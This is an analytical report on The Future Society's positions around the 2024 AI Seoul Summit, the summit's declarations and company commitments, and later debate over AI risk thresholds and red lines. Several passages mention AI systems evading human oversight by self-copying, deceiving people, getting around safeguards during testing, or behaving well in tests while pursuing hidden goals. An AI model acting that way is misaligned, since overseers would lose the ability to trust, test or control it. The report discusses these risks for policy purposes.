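# The Future Society's recommendations for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and its assessment of the results

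## What The Future Society asked for before the Seoul summit

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Governments, AI companies and civil society groups took part. Several AI policy nonprofits, including The Future Society (TFS), had a stake in its outcome.

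TFS is an independent nonprofit based in the United States and Europe. According to its own entry on the charity listings site Idealist, *The Future Society*, it has advised decision-makers since 2014 and develops and lobbies for AI rules ranging from binding laws to voluntary principles and corporate policies. It also organises the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a conference it founded in 2019 with the law and technology group ELONtech, according to *Fourth Edition of The Athens Roundtable Program*. The summits mattered to TFS because much of what they produced was voluntary frameworks, and because outside experts could contribute. For the Paris summit of February 2025, TFS led a consultation of more than 200 experts, which it described in *Citizens and Experts Unite*.

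Searches in late 2026 found neither TFS's recommendations for Seoul nor a reliable report of them, so it is unclear what TFS asked for and whether it asked for more or less than other groups did.

TFS's later publications show where its interests went, but they are poor evidence for what it wanted in May 2024. In September 2025 TFS co-presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on unacceptable AI risks, at the United Nations General Assembly. That December about 140 people attended the Athens Roundtable in London. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) lists the dangers for which they discussed internationally enforceable thresholds, from chemical and biological weapons to large-scale manipulation. A companion report, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, leaves open whether voluntary industry promises can ever replace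 legal obligations. Both reports date from more than a year and a half after Seoul and mostly record what participants discussed. In the companion report, TFS warned that the ideas had support among participants but were not a consensus.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

At the Bletchley summit, representatives of 28 countries agreed to support research into AI safety and named biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of particular concern. In its chair's statement, the UK government wrote that participants had also raised "a number of more ambitious policies around AI safety" and would return to them at the summits in South Korea and France. The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, noted in its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* that the signatories had not agreed on any criterion for distinguishing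 systems that pose catastrophic risks from other systems.

The Seoul summit was a smaller event, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls a "mini summit" in *The AI Seoul Summit*. Heads of state and government met by video on the first day, and digital ministers met in person on the second. A separate conference, the AI Global Forum, ran alongside the summit with mostly the same participants. The hosts also widened the agenda by adding innovation and inclusivity to safety. Shortly before the summit, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, published a joint article on "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", as the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* recounts. Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, presented the two added themes as an expansion of what Bletchley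 had begun, and counted a deepening digital divide among the risks of AI. "Inclusivity" also referred to who gets to take part in the discussion. After Bletchley, civil society groups and trade unions had complained that the organisers left out workers and others whom AI affects. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reports this complaint alongside the Seoul signatories' promise to include a wide range of stakeholders. Some groups wanted a narrower agenda. ICFG urged governments to keep catastrophic risk as the central focus of the summits, arguing that this was their original purpose and that dangers of that size need an international response.

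### Frontier AI and three kinds of threshold

The summit's safety discussions concerned "frontier AI". According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the term means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. Because this definition is relative, a model that counts as frontier AI one year may fall well behind the frontier the next, even if its capabilities don't change. A government that wants to attach duties to particular models therefore needs a separate threshold. The OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute, in their session *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), described thresholds in general as predefined points at which developers must take additional measures to reduce risk. Proposals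 differ in the quantity they use to set the threshold.

The simplest quantity is the computing power used to train a model, counted in elementary arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate the total before training starts. The EU's AI Act attaches some duties to models above 10^25 operations, and the US executive order in force at the time of the summit used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. Such a threshold is easy to check and applies equally to every company, but training computation is a weak indicator of what a model can do.

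A capability threshold addresses that directly by specifying something a model must not be able to do unless safeguards are in place. Evaluators then test whether the model can do it. Two of the examples in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* are a model helping malicious actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model evading human oversight by copying itself and adapting without human help. A threshold is only as reliable as the tests, since evaluators can fail to draw out an ability the model has.

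A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm can be before it is intolerable. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* explained it as the point at which the risks from a model would be unacceptable without safeguards. To see how this differs from a capability threshold, suppose governments decide that no model may add more than one chance in 10,000 per year of an attack that kills a thousand people, and experts put the added chance from a certain unprotected model at one in 2,000. That is five times too high, so safeguards would have to prevent at least four out of five such attacks to make the model acceptable. They would lower the risk without changing the model's capabilities. The experts' figure would be hard to estimate, because nobody has a record of past attacks from which to calculate it. This is presumably why ministers at Seoul, when they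 agreed to work on shared *risk* thresholds, also spoke of deciding when a model's *capabilities* could pose severe risks.

### Two other proposals for Seoul

ICFG based its threshold on computing power. It asked the governments at Seoul to recognise jointly that any model trained with 10^25 or more operations is high-risk and needs to be regulated accordingly. ICFG reasoned that the most capable models take far more computation than the rest, so the threshold would cover only a small number of them and leave most AI research unaffected. In a note at the head of the paper, it called 10^25 the edge of an "unknown frontier", beyond which nobody yet knew how capable or safe a model would be.

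ICFG wrote in the note that governments should raise the threshold once models above it prove safe. It also wrote that they must lower the threshold periodically, because better algorithms and hardware make it possible to do more with the same amount of computation. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but they would move the threshold in opposite directions, and ICFG offered no rule for choosing between them.

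It attached two prohibitions to this scheme. The first banned releasing the code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of any model above the line. ICFG argued that such a model is expensive to train but cheap to misuse for anyone who has a copy. The second barred developers from building "long-term planning agents" until they knew how to make them understandable and fully controllable. ICFG used this term for systems that carry out complex strategies in many steps and form internal goals that their makers cannot see.

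The ban on releasing models would be fairly easy to check, both in the summit's text and afterwards in what companies published. The ban on planning agents would be harder to check. ICFG argued, as part of its case, that existing tests cannot clearly detect or predict hidden internal goals. If that is right, a regulator could not reliably tell which systems the ban covered, and a government could sign up to it even though nobody could later show that a company had broken it. ICFG also asked governments to hold a summit twice a year and to name at Seoul the country that would follow France as host, and both of these requests were easier to verify.

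The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a separate organisation from TFS, published its proposals on 20 May 2024, the day before the summit opened. In *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, Bello (2024) asked above all that the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator. She asked for this because she saw the Seoul and Paris summits as steps towards an international agency for AI, which the UN Secretary-General had called for.

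Anyone can easily check whether a coordinator has been appointed, but Bello's other recommendations vary in how easy they are to verify. She wanted "compatible binding guardrails", which governments could satisfy with national laws that fit together, and credible outside evaluations of advanced models in each jurisdiction. An observer could look for both, though people would argue over what counts as credible. Her requests that governments prioritize safety research and cooperate internationally are too general to check. She also listed risk thresholds among several things for countries to create jointly, but did not define them or propose a level. Her request that governments and other stakeholders agree on common frameworks for developing proposals before the summit in France comes closest to setting a deadline.

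The date of Bello's statement also limits how much it could have influenced the summit. She already knew that leaders were expected to sign a declaration and ministers a statement, and she knew the title of the planned annex on safety science. With the texts that far along, a new demand had little chance of being included, so her proposals make more sense as an agenda for the months before Paris.

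ICFG was much more demanding than FLI about the models themselves. Its recommendations included a fixed number and two prohibitions, while FLI named no model or activity that governments should forbid. FLI went further on institutions, asking for a permanent post and eventually an agency where ICFG wanted more summits. Such bodies could keep working between summits, and could continue if governments lost interest in holding them.

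## What was agreed in Seoul and how The Future Society judged it

National leaders adopted one political text at Seoul, ministers adopted another, and 16 companies agreed to a third. None has legal force. The companies' text contains the most specific promises, including one to abandon a model in some circumstances.

### The Seoul Declaration and its annex

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign this one. CSIS notes that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting on the second day.

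Most of the Declaration's nine paragraphs list things that the leaders recognise, support or call for. They recognised, for example, that safety, innovation and inclusivity are interrelated, and that different countries' rules for AI should work together. They wrote only once that they "will" do something, which was to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. The word "threshold" does not appear in the text.

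The leaders mention frontier AI in a single sentence, where they recognise that the organisations developing and deploying it have a particular responsibility and "note" the companies' commitments. But they "welcome" the annex on safety science. In diplomatic drafting, governments usually note a document to record that it exists without endorsing it, so the leaders seem to have held back from endorsing the companies' promises, even though two of the governments taking part had just announced them.

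The annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, has the same signatories and is more concrete. The leaders wanted their AI safety institutes and similar public bodies to use compatible testing methods. They listed possible steps, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harmful incidents, and building tests and data sets together.

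Compatible tests matter a great deal for thresholds. For example, two institutes might want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One gives the model a virology exam, and the other measures whether novices complete laboratory tasks faster with its help. The model could pass the exam easily but help the novices little, and the institutes would then disagree about whether it had crossed the same threshold.

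The leaders hedged all of this. The steps "may include" those on the list, and governments would share information about their models only "as appropriate". The network of institutes was a "shared ambition", with no budget, secretariat or starting date. But Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it at the summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, and its experts first met in November 2024. Nine of the annex's eleven signatories became initial members. Germany and Italy did not, and Kenya joined without having signed.

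### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted a longer document, the Ministerial Statement. The 27 countries were the ten behind the Declaration and 17 others, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* reports that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements", but the Ministerial Statement's own list of countries, which is the better evidence, does not include China.

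The ministers were much more specific about danger than the leaders had been. They thought AI could pose severe risks if it could help non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or getting around safeguards. They did not mention cyberattacks, although cybersecurity had been a concern at Bletchley.

The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would do so "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. Computer Weekly reported that the countries had "committed to developing shared risk thresholds", which overstates it, because governments could have done everything they described by drafting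 proposals, without adopting any of them.

A severe risk also differs from an intolerable one. The ministers planned to identify the point at which a model without safeguards would be severely dangerous. A government that knows that point can tell when a developer needs safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place, or when the developer has to stop. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, made the same distinction in the UK government's announcement. Under the plan she described, the decision to stop lay with companies, which would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on "thresholds where risks become severe".

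The ministers also wrote four times that they were "committed" to something, each time in the parts on innovation and inclusivity: a good environment for AI innovation, access to AI resources, AI education, and support for advances in the technology. In the part on safety, they used the verbs recognise, acknowledge, affirm and plan instead. This difference is only modest evidence of their priorities, since a commitment to "promoting AI education" is also too vague to bind anyone.

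### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the companies' commitments on the first day of the summit. The 16 original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. The British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025 that added more organisations. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories in total, including the chipmaker NVIDIA.

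The companies agreed to pursue three outcomes: to manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, to be accountable for doing so, and to be suitably open with outsiders about how they do it. The promises about thresholds belong to the first outcome and follow one another in order:

1. The company assesses a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
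2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them adequately, and it checks how close its models are to them.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds. These could include changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from theft.
4. If no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

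The companies also promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the French summit. Freshfields counts this deadline and the promise not to proceed among the main points of the text.

The fourth step covers development, which Donelan's summary left out, as well as release. This makes the promise considerably stronger, because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release, or the model could do harm while only the company's staff were using it.

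Its strength still depends on the second step, because each company sets its own thresholds. The commitments call for companies to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they arrived at their thresholds, but no outsider has to approve them. Suppose one company decides a model is intolerable if it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while a second sets its threshold at helping an expert design a new one. The first company could not release a model that can do the former but not the latter, but the second could sell it, and both would have kept their promise. The second company's commercial advantage would give the first a reason to relax its threshold, and the commitments do not forbid this.

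Each company also judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It should take outside evaluations into account, but only as appropriate. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should then share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. The exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model could help build a weapon would be dangerous to publish, but it also makes it harder for the public to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

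The text provides for no penalties, inspectors or complaints procedure. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, accordingly lists it as not enacted in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company that broke its promise would risk damage to its reputation and perhaps stricter laws later.

### What The Future Society wrote about the results

Searches in late 2026 also found no TFS assessment of the Seoul agreements as a whole, so its view of the Declaration, the Ministerial Statement and the companies' commitments is unclear. TFS did write about one result of the summit, the network of safety institutes.

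In *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, members of TFS called the network "commendable" but asked whether a collaborative body could effectively govern a technology that changes so quickly and matters so much to national security and competitiveness. The Seoul annex gives some grounds for this doubt. In it, leaders promised to share information "as appropriate", which leaves governments free to withhold test results from each other, and a government that regards its companies' models as a strategic asset has a motive to do so. But the annex does not give the network the job of governing AI. The leaders wanted scientific cooperation that might help them align their policies, which a network could do well without any power over developers.

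TFS also reviewed the governments' commitments and how the institutes already worked together, and published a report, *Weaving a Safety Net*, ahead of the network's first meeting. TFS's staff page for Niki Iliadis says the report is about how the network could be structured and fit into the wider governance of AI. So half a year after Seoul, TFS was still treating the network's structure as an open question, as one would expect given that the leaders had left it out of the annex.

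The same page summarises two submissions TFS made to the US government in 2023, which give a rough idea of what it supported before Seoul. In one, TFS called for third-party assessments and audits of general-purpose AI, tools that let affected people contest a system's effects on them, and regulation that applies across sectors. In the other, it asked for security standards, frameworks for measurement and evaluation, and an industry-wide code of conduct.

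The table below compares several of these positions, and the proposals ICFG and Bello made for the summit, with the Seoul texts. TFS did not address its 2023 positions to Seoul, so they cannot be treated as its missing recommendations. The results in the last column come from comparing the texts, not from TFS's own assessment.

| Proposal | Source | Closest match in the Seoul texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
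| Third-party assessments and audits | TFS, 2023 | Ministers recognise their role in promoting "credible external evaluations"; companies consider outside evaluations as appropriate | Partly met |
| Tools for affected people to contest AI systems | TFS, 2023 | Ministers encourage developers to "remedy adverse impacts" | Not met |
| Measurement and evaluation frameworks | TFS, 2023 | Leaders intend to make testing methods compatible | Partly met |
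| Industry-wide code of conduct | TFS, 2023 | 16 companies make common commitments; leaders support an existing code of the G7 countries | Partly met |
| High-risk status for models trained with 10^25 operations or more | ICFG | None; computing power is not among the ministers' criteria for assessing risk | Not met |
| Ban on releasing the weights of such models | ICFG | None | Not met |
| Ban on long-term planning agents until developers can control them | ICFG | Ministers want more data on "highly advanced agentic capabilities" and safeguards such as human oversight | Not met |
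| Two summits a year, and a host to follow France | ICFG | Leaders look forward to the summit in France | Not met |
| Formal cooperation between institutes, with a coordinator | Bello | Leaders express an ambition to build a network | Partly met |
| Compatible binding guardrails | Bello | Leaders recognise the importance of "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" | Partly met |
| Jointly created risk thresholds | Bello | Ministers plan to identify thresholds and develop proposals before Paris | Partly met |

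The summit agreed to nothing ICFG asked for and to part of each of Bello's proposals in the table. This is weak evidence about their influence, because the texts were already well advanced when Bello wrote. She also asked mostly for processes, which governments can start without giving anything up, whereas ICFG wanted governments to forbid products that companies in several signatory countries were building.

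### Other assessments of the summit

CSIS gave the most favourable reading of the network. It noted that Japan, South Korea and Canada had followed the United States and Britain in announcing safety institutes, and that the EU had suggested its AI Office would fill the same role. It thought Bletchley had established the idea of a safety institute and Seoul had brought it to significant international scale. CSIS expected governments' capacity to work on AI safety to "increase dramatically" as a result.

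CSIS counted new institutions, and by that measure Seoul did well, since the network had ten members and met within six months. But announcing an institute does not show how many staff it will have or whether companies will let it test their models. TFS asked whether this kind of cooperation could govern AI. More institutes would not settle that question, because an institute can discover that a model is dangerous and still have no power to stop its release.

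Bello also approved of the network. She told Computer Weekly that cooperation between the existing research bodies was "a very practical outcome", and repeated that it now needed a coordinator. She was pleased that the governments had unanimously welcomed an interim international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, because they could base policy on it. Her colleague Mark Brakel was less satisfied with the companies' promises. "Goodwill alone is not sufficient", he told Euronews, and the Future of Life Institute repeated the remark in its newsletter. The Washington Times (2024) reported that some critics thought the voluntary commitments fell far short of what the technology required.

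A spokesperson for the British government's technology department defended the commitments in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, calling them a "historic first" and arguing that they set a precedent for global standards because companies from the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China had all agreed to them. The commitments did have broad support. A Chinese developer accepted the same wording as its American competitors, although China's government signed neither of the summit's political texts. But the commitments were incomplete as a standard, because they gave the companies a common procedure and left each company to set its own limits.

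Another complaint was that the Seoul summit had shifted away from safety. Whitfield made it in *The AI Safety Summit process*, calling the summit a "muted follow-up" to Bletchley. CSIS conceded that this criticism "has some merit", because a focus on safety had set the first summit apart from the many other international meetings on AI. The criticism is also supported by the ministers' statements, which tended to make commitments only on innovation and inclusivity. But the wider agenda had not displaced safety, since the ministers' passages on weapons and on evading oversight were far more detailed than anything in the leaders' Declaration.

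Some civil society groups welcomed the wider agenda and wanted more people involved in it. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, written by Leslie for the Institute for the Future of Work, welcomed the discussion of AI's effects on jobs and looked to the French organisers to open the process to academia and civil society. The guest list may be why. Only ten academic and civil society organisations were invited to the summit, where 27 countries signed the Ministerial Statement and 16 companies made commitments. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, was one of the ten and brought a Chinese voice to the session on safety testing and research. But ten organisations are a small group to speak for everyone outside government and industry, and the leaders had promised to include "a wide range" of people in these discussions.

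## The call for risk thresholds before Paris and what came of it

In the Seoul texts, companies and governments both set the next summit, the Paris AI Action Summit of 10–11 February 2025, as the target date for their work on thresholds. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, including their thresholds, by then. Governments said only that they hoped to develop proposals for shared thresholds by that date.

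TFS's own demand is less clear. Searches found no TFS text from 2024 that names a level of risk, a body to set it and a date. The closest is the consultation of citizens and experts for the Paris summit, in which TFS led the experts' part. TFS listed five areas "requiring immediate attention at the Summit", and under shared standards for safe AI it reported strong support for "clear thresholds for oversight". The date was therefore the summit itself, but the published summary does not specify what the thresholds would measure or who would set them. The demand came from the participants, and TFS passed it on.

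A threshold for oversight may also be weaker than a risk threshold. It marks the point at which a regulator should start looking closely at a model, for example by requiring an audit, while a risk threshold marks the point at which a developer should stop. On that reading, the participants asked for less than the companies had already promised at Seoul.

The same participants asked for an "AI Corporation Commitments Report Card" to grade companies on whether they had kept their commitments. The experts came from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. TFS's description of the group does not mention AI companies, so the experts' support for thresholds is little indication of whether developers would have accepted them.

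### Should public bodies set the thresholds?

The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* asked governments to establish interim risk thresholds, agree on standard terms and commit to creating national regulators. This was a change of approach for the think tank, which had proposed a threshold for Seoul, under the name ICFG, based on computing power rather than on risk itself.

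One argument for thresholds is that companies otherwise set their own limits and judge their own compliance while competing with each other. As precedent, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* cited civil nuclear power and aviation, where regulators put numbers on acceptable risk. American and European aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator uses one chance in 10,000 per year of operation as a benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core.

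Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two independent control units fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation works because engineers have long records of how often such parts fail and can check that one part's failure does not cause another's.

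An AI developer has neither advantage, because a language model has no parts with known failure rates and the danger often comes from people who keep trying until a safeguard fails. A thousand failed attempts to extract instructions for a weapon do not show that the next will fail, because attackers learn from each other. The precedents show that a public body can set and enforce a numerical limit, but they don't offer a way to find out whether a model meets it.

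The best reason for waiting is that governments acting too early may choose a numerical threshold that nobody can verify, or one that soon stops reflecting the danger. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), by The Future Society (TFS), records several versions of this problem that experts raised at a TFS event in December 2025. AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, and they do so gradually, so any point at which governments call a halt will look arbitrary. A model might behave well in tests while pursuing other goals. And if better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computation, a limit on computation will miss dangerous models.

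Some participants also warned that regulators may never act on manipulation if they must first have "quantifiable evidence", because the harm builds up slowly and differs from person to person. The same could happen with rare catastrophes, for which good statistics would exist only after several had occurred.

If a limit is too strict, people lose useful products until someone corrects it, whereas a limit that is too lax may allow an attack that nobody can undo. This is a reason to set limits early for the most severe harms. It is a weaker reason for ordinary harms, where a broad restriction can itself do damage. Participants at the same event feared, for instance, that bans meant to protect children would restrict their freedom of expression.

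The Centre for Future Generations proposed an interim threshold, which is a sensible answer to much of this as long as governments say in advance what evidence would make them change it. Otherwise companies will lobby to relax it whenever it starts to constrain them. Waiting is also much easier to justify for a threshold set as a precise probability than for a rule that developers must show certain safeguards before releasing a model with a certain ability. Regulators could have started with such a rule in 2025.

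### What existed by February 2025

The companies' record was mixed. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, a civil society group released a "Seoul Commitment Tracker" after the 10 February deadline. The group found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

Those figures add up to the 16 original signatories, so the tracker presumably left out the companies that joined later. Counts of compliance can differ depending on whether they include partial compliance, since six companies did everything they promised and ten did at least part of it. Neither count measures how safe the companies' thresholds were, because a company with a permissive threshold could score as well as one with a strict threshold.

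Governments produced less. The statement from the 2025 AI Action Summit set no risk thresholds. It mentioned the participation of more than 100 countries and the aims of advancing the public interest, bridging digital divides and speeding up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it, although the British government had co-hosted the Seoul summit and promised to keep leading on thresholds.

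The shift was visible before the summit ended. The defence think tank RUSI, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, described a leaked draft as "bereft of firm commitments" and said it barely alluded to the aims of Bletchley. RUSI also relayed a Times report that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. On the second day the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety".

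American pressure is only part of the explanation. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, leaders preferred to talk about AI's benefits and about speeding it up, while industry and investors looked for business. Much of the discussion of frontier risks took place at side events, and many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed. A shared threshold would have required governments to agree to something that could slow their own companies, at a meeting where many of them were competing for investment.

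### How The Future Society judged Paris

On 28 February 2025, TFS published *Did the Paris AI Action Summit Deliver on the Priorities of Citizens and Experts?* The assessment compared the summit's results with 15 deliverables from the consultation of 11,661 citizens and more than 200 experts. TFS concluded that the summit had implemented 55% of the recommendations and that risk thresholds were among the gaps.

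The number of people consulted lends the list some weight, but the experts and citizens did different work. The citizens answered an open question online, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, which is also the title of the 2024 report on their half of the consultation. Open questions are good for collecting ideas, but they don't show how many citizens would put thresholds ahead of, say, education. People who choose to answer an online consultation may also differ from those who don't. TFS lists the call for thresholds among the ideas that the experts and citizens together supported, but it would be wrong to read it as a demand by 11,661 people.

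The percentage also doesn't match a whole number of the 15 deliverables, since eight would be 53% and nine would be 60%. TFS must therefore have given partial credit for some deliverables or counted smaller recommendations within them, and readers need to know which before comparing the percentage with other figures.

More importantly, such a percentage gives every item equal weight. The consultation had proposed a "GreenAI Leaderboard", and the summit launched an AI Energy Score Leaderboard, which ranks models by energy use. The leaderboard is useful, but an organisation can set one up without any government's agreement. Thresholds for dangerous models would need many governments to agree and would restrict some of the world's richest companies. If the summit had delivered eight of the 15 items and thresholds were one of the seven missing, an equal count would give 53%. Giving thresholds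 five times the weight of any other item would reduce the score to 42%. Neither weighting is correct in itself, but the score depends heavily on the choice.

The items most likely to succeed were also the easiest to carry out, since a host can announce a leaderboard or a research body within months. The 55% figure is a fair rough measure of how much of the consultation the organisers took up. TFS's separate finding about thresholds is more informative about how much safer the summit made people, which the 55% measures poorly.

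TFS's own staff seem to have seen this. In a publication by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) that April, Niki Iliadis, TFS's director of global AI governance, credited the summit with the leaderboard, observatories for AI's effects on work, and a new foundation called Current AI. But she warned that without "concrete, enforceable governance mechanisms" major risks would probably remain unchecked. To find out which measures were most urgent, TFS and Renaissance Numérique held a workshop with 61 participants alongside the summit, and TFS surveyed 44 civil society organisations, which ranked ten possible mechanisms (The Future Society, *International AI Governance*). A ranking avoids the main fault of the percentage because respondents have to say what matters more.

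### From thresholds to red lines

By September 2025 TFS had adopted a different term, "red lines". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which it helped to launch, warned that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and that people might find it increasingly hard to keep control. More than 70 organisations signed it.

A red line is a prohibition, and some red lines can be applied without measuring risk. At the Athens Roundtable that December, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in one session. One of their ideas was to ban models from updating their own weights in real time without human control. An inspector with access to a company's systems could check for this without estimating any probability. A ban on AI systems that can launch nuclear weapons on their own is similarly clear in principle.

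Other red lines include a threshold that nobody has set. Participants discussed keeping a system off the market if it could change people's beliefs on a scale that threatens the autonomy of "a large proportion of users". A regulator would have to decide what proportion is large. To help, participants suggested "uplift studies", which compare people working alone, people working with an AI system and the system working by itself. Suppose canvassers alone change four minds in a hundred, and canvassers with AI change 12. The study would show that the system triples their success, but whether that is unacceptable is a political decision.

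In its account of the session, The Future Society proposes automatic restrictions when a model's abilities pass certain milestones, but acknowledges that the thresholds are "yet to be defined". Eighteen months after Seoul, the organization had a much longer list of dangers but still no defined thresholds.

The session produced a detailed proposal for who should set the risk thresholds. Governments would decide on acceptable levels of risk and license private organisations to certify models. The certifiers would set technical criteria for meeting those levels and test models against them. A developer that failed the tests could lose its licence to operate. Participants compared this with UL Solutions, which certifies product safety.

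This divides the work sensibly, since elected governments would decide how much risk is tolerable and specialists would do the testing. But developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, which would give certifiers a reason to be lenient. Governments would need enough expertise to notice lenient certification and withdraw a licence.

Participants also made a more modest recommendation, that regulators hold companies to the limits in their own frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Regulators could start at once because these frameworks already exist. But a company has a reason to make weaker commitments if it expects a regulator to enforce them.

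Companies can also change their frameworks. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, two months after the Paris deadline, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company's lax safeguards can now be a reason for another to loosen its own, although OpenAI set conditions, including that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

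New American state laws turn part of the companies' Seoul promise into a legal duty, but they do not set the shared thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It does not say how likely such an incident may be, so companies still choose the level of risk they will tolerate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

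### Thresholds in 2026

Participants at the Athens Roundtable thought summits were promising places to define thresholds for particular red lines, building on the companies' Seoul commitments, and named the AI Impact Summit in India on 19–20 February 2026 as one opportunity. TFS took part in that summit and held a workshop on red lines the following week at the conference of IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. TFS evidently did not think the summit had settled the thresholds. Its summary of the workshop, published in March and listed in its *Research and Insights*, still named agreement on thresholds as a requirement for enforceable red lines, along with means of verification and diplomatic coalitions. TFS thought progress on all of these was "within reach".

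Governments went further in the autumn. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, cites cases of AI systems getting around safeguards during testing as a reason for the appeal. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they wanted mandatory testing and were considering an international oversight body. By 6 November, thirty countries and the EU had endorsed the call, according to The Future Society.

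Mandatory testing would go far beyond Seoul, where companies agreed only to consider outside evaluations as appropriate. It would also make the lack of thresholds a bigger problem. If a government made a developer test a model and learned that it gives novices some help with a biological weapon, the government would have to decide whether that was too much help. Without a threshold, it would be deciding under pressure, after the developer had finished an expensive model and was ready to release it.

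TFS responded with five recommendations. The first was to agree on verifiable rules and build the means of checking them. In September it had published research priorities for verifying an international agreement to slow AI development. Participants at the Roundtable had widely agreed that red lines had to come before durable enforcement, though many feared that red lines without verification would be purely symbolic. TFS's advice in November put more weight on that fear. It is good advice for governments that distrust each other, but it could lead them to choose limits that are easy to check over limits on the worst dangers. For example, training computation is much easier to verify than deception.

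On 9 November 2026, the French president's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The version on the Dutch government's website, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call was too weak to be effective. A shutdown mechanism is worth having, but a company also needs thresholds that determine when to use it.
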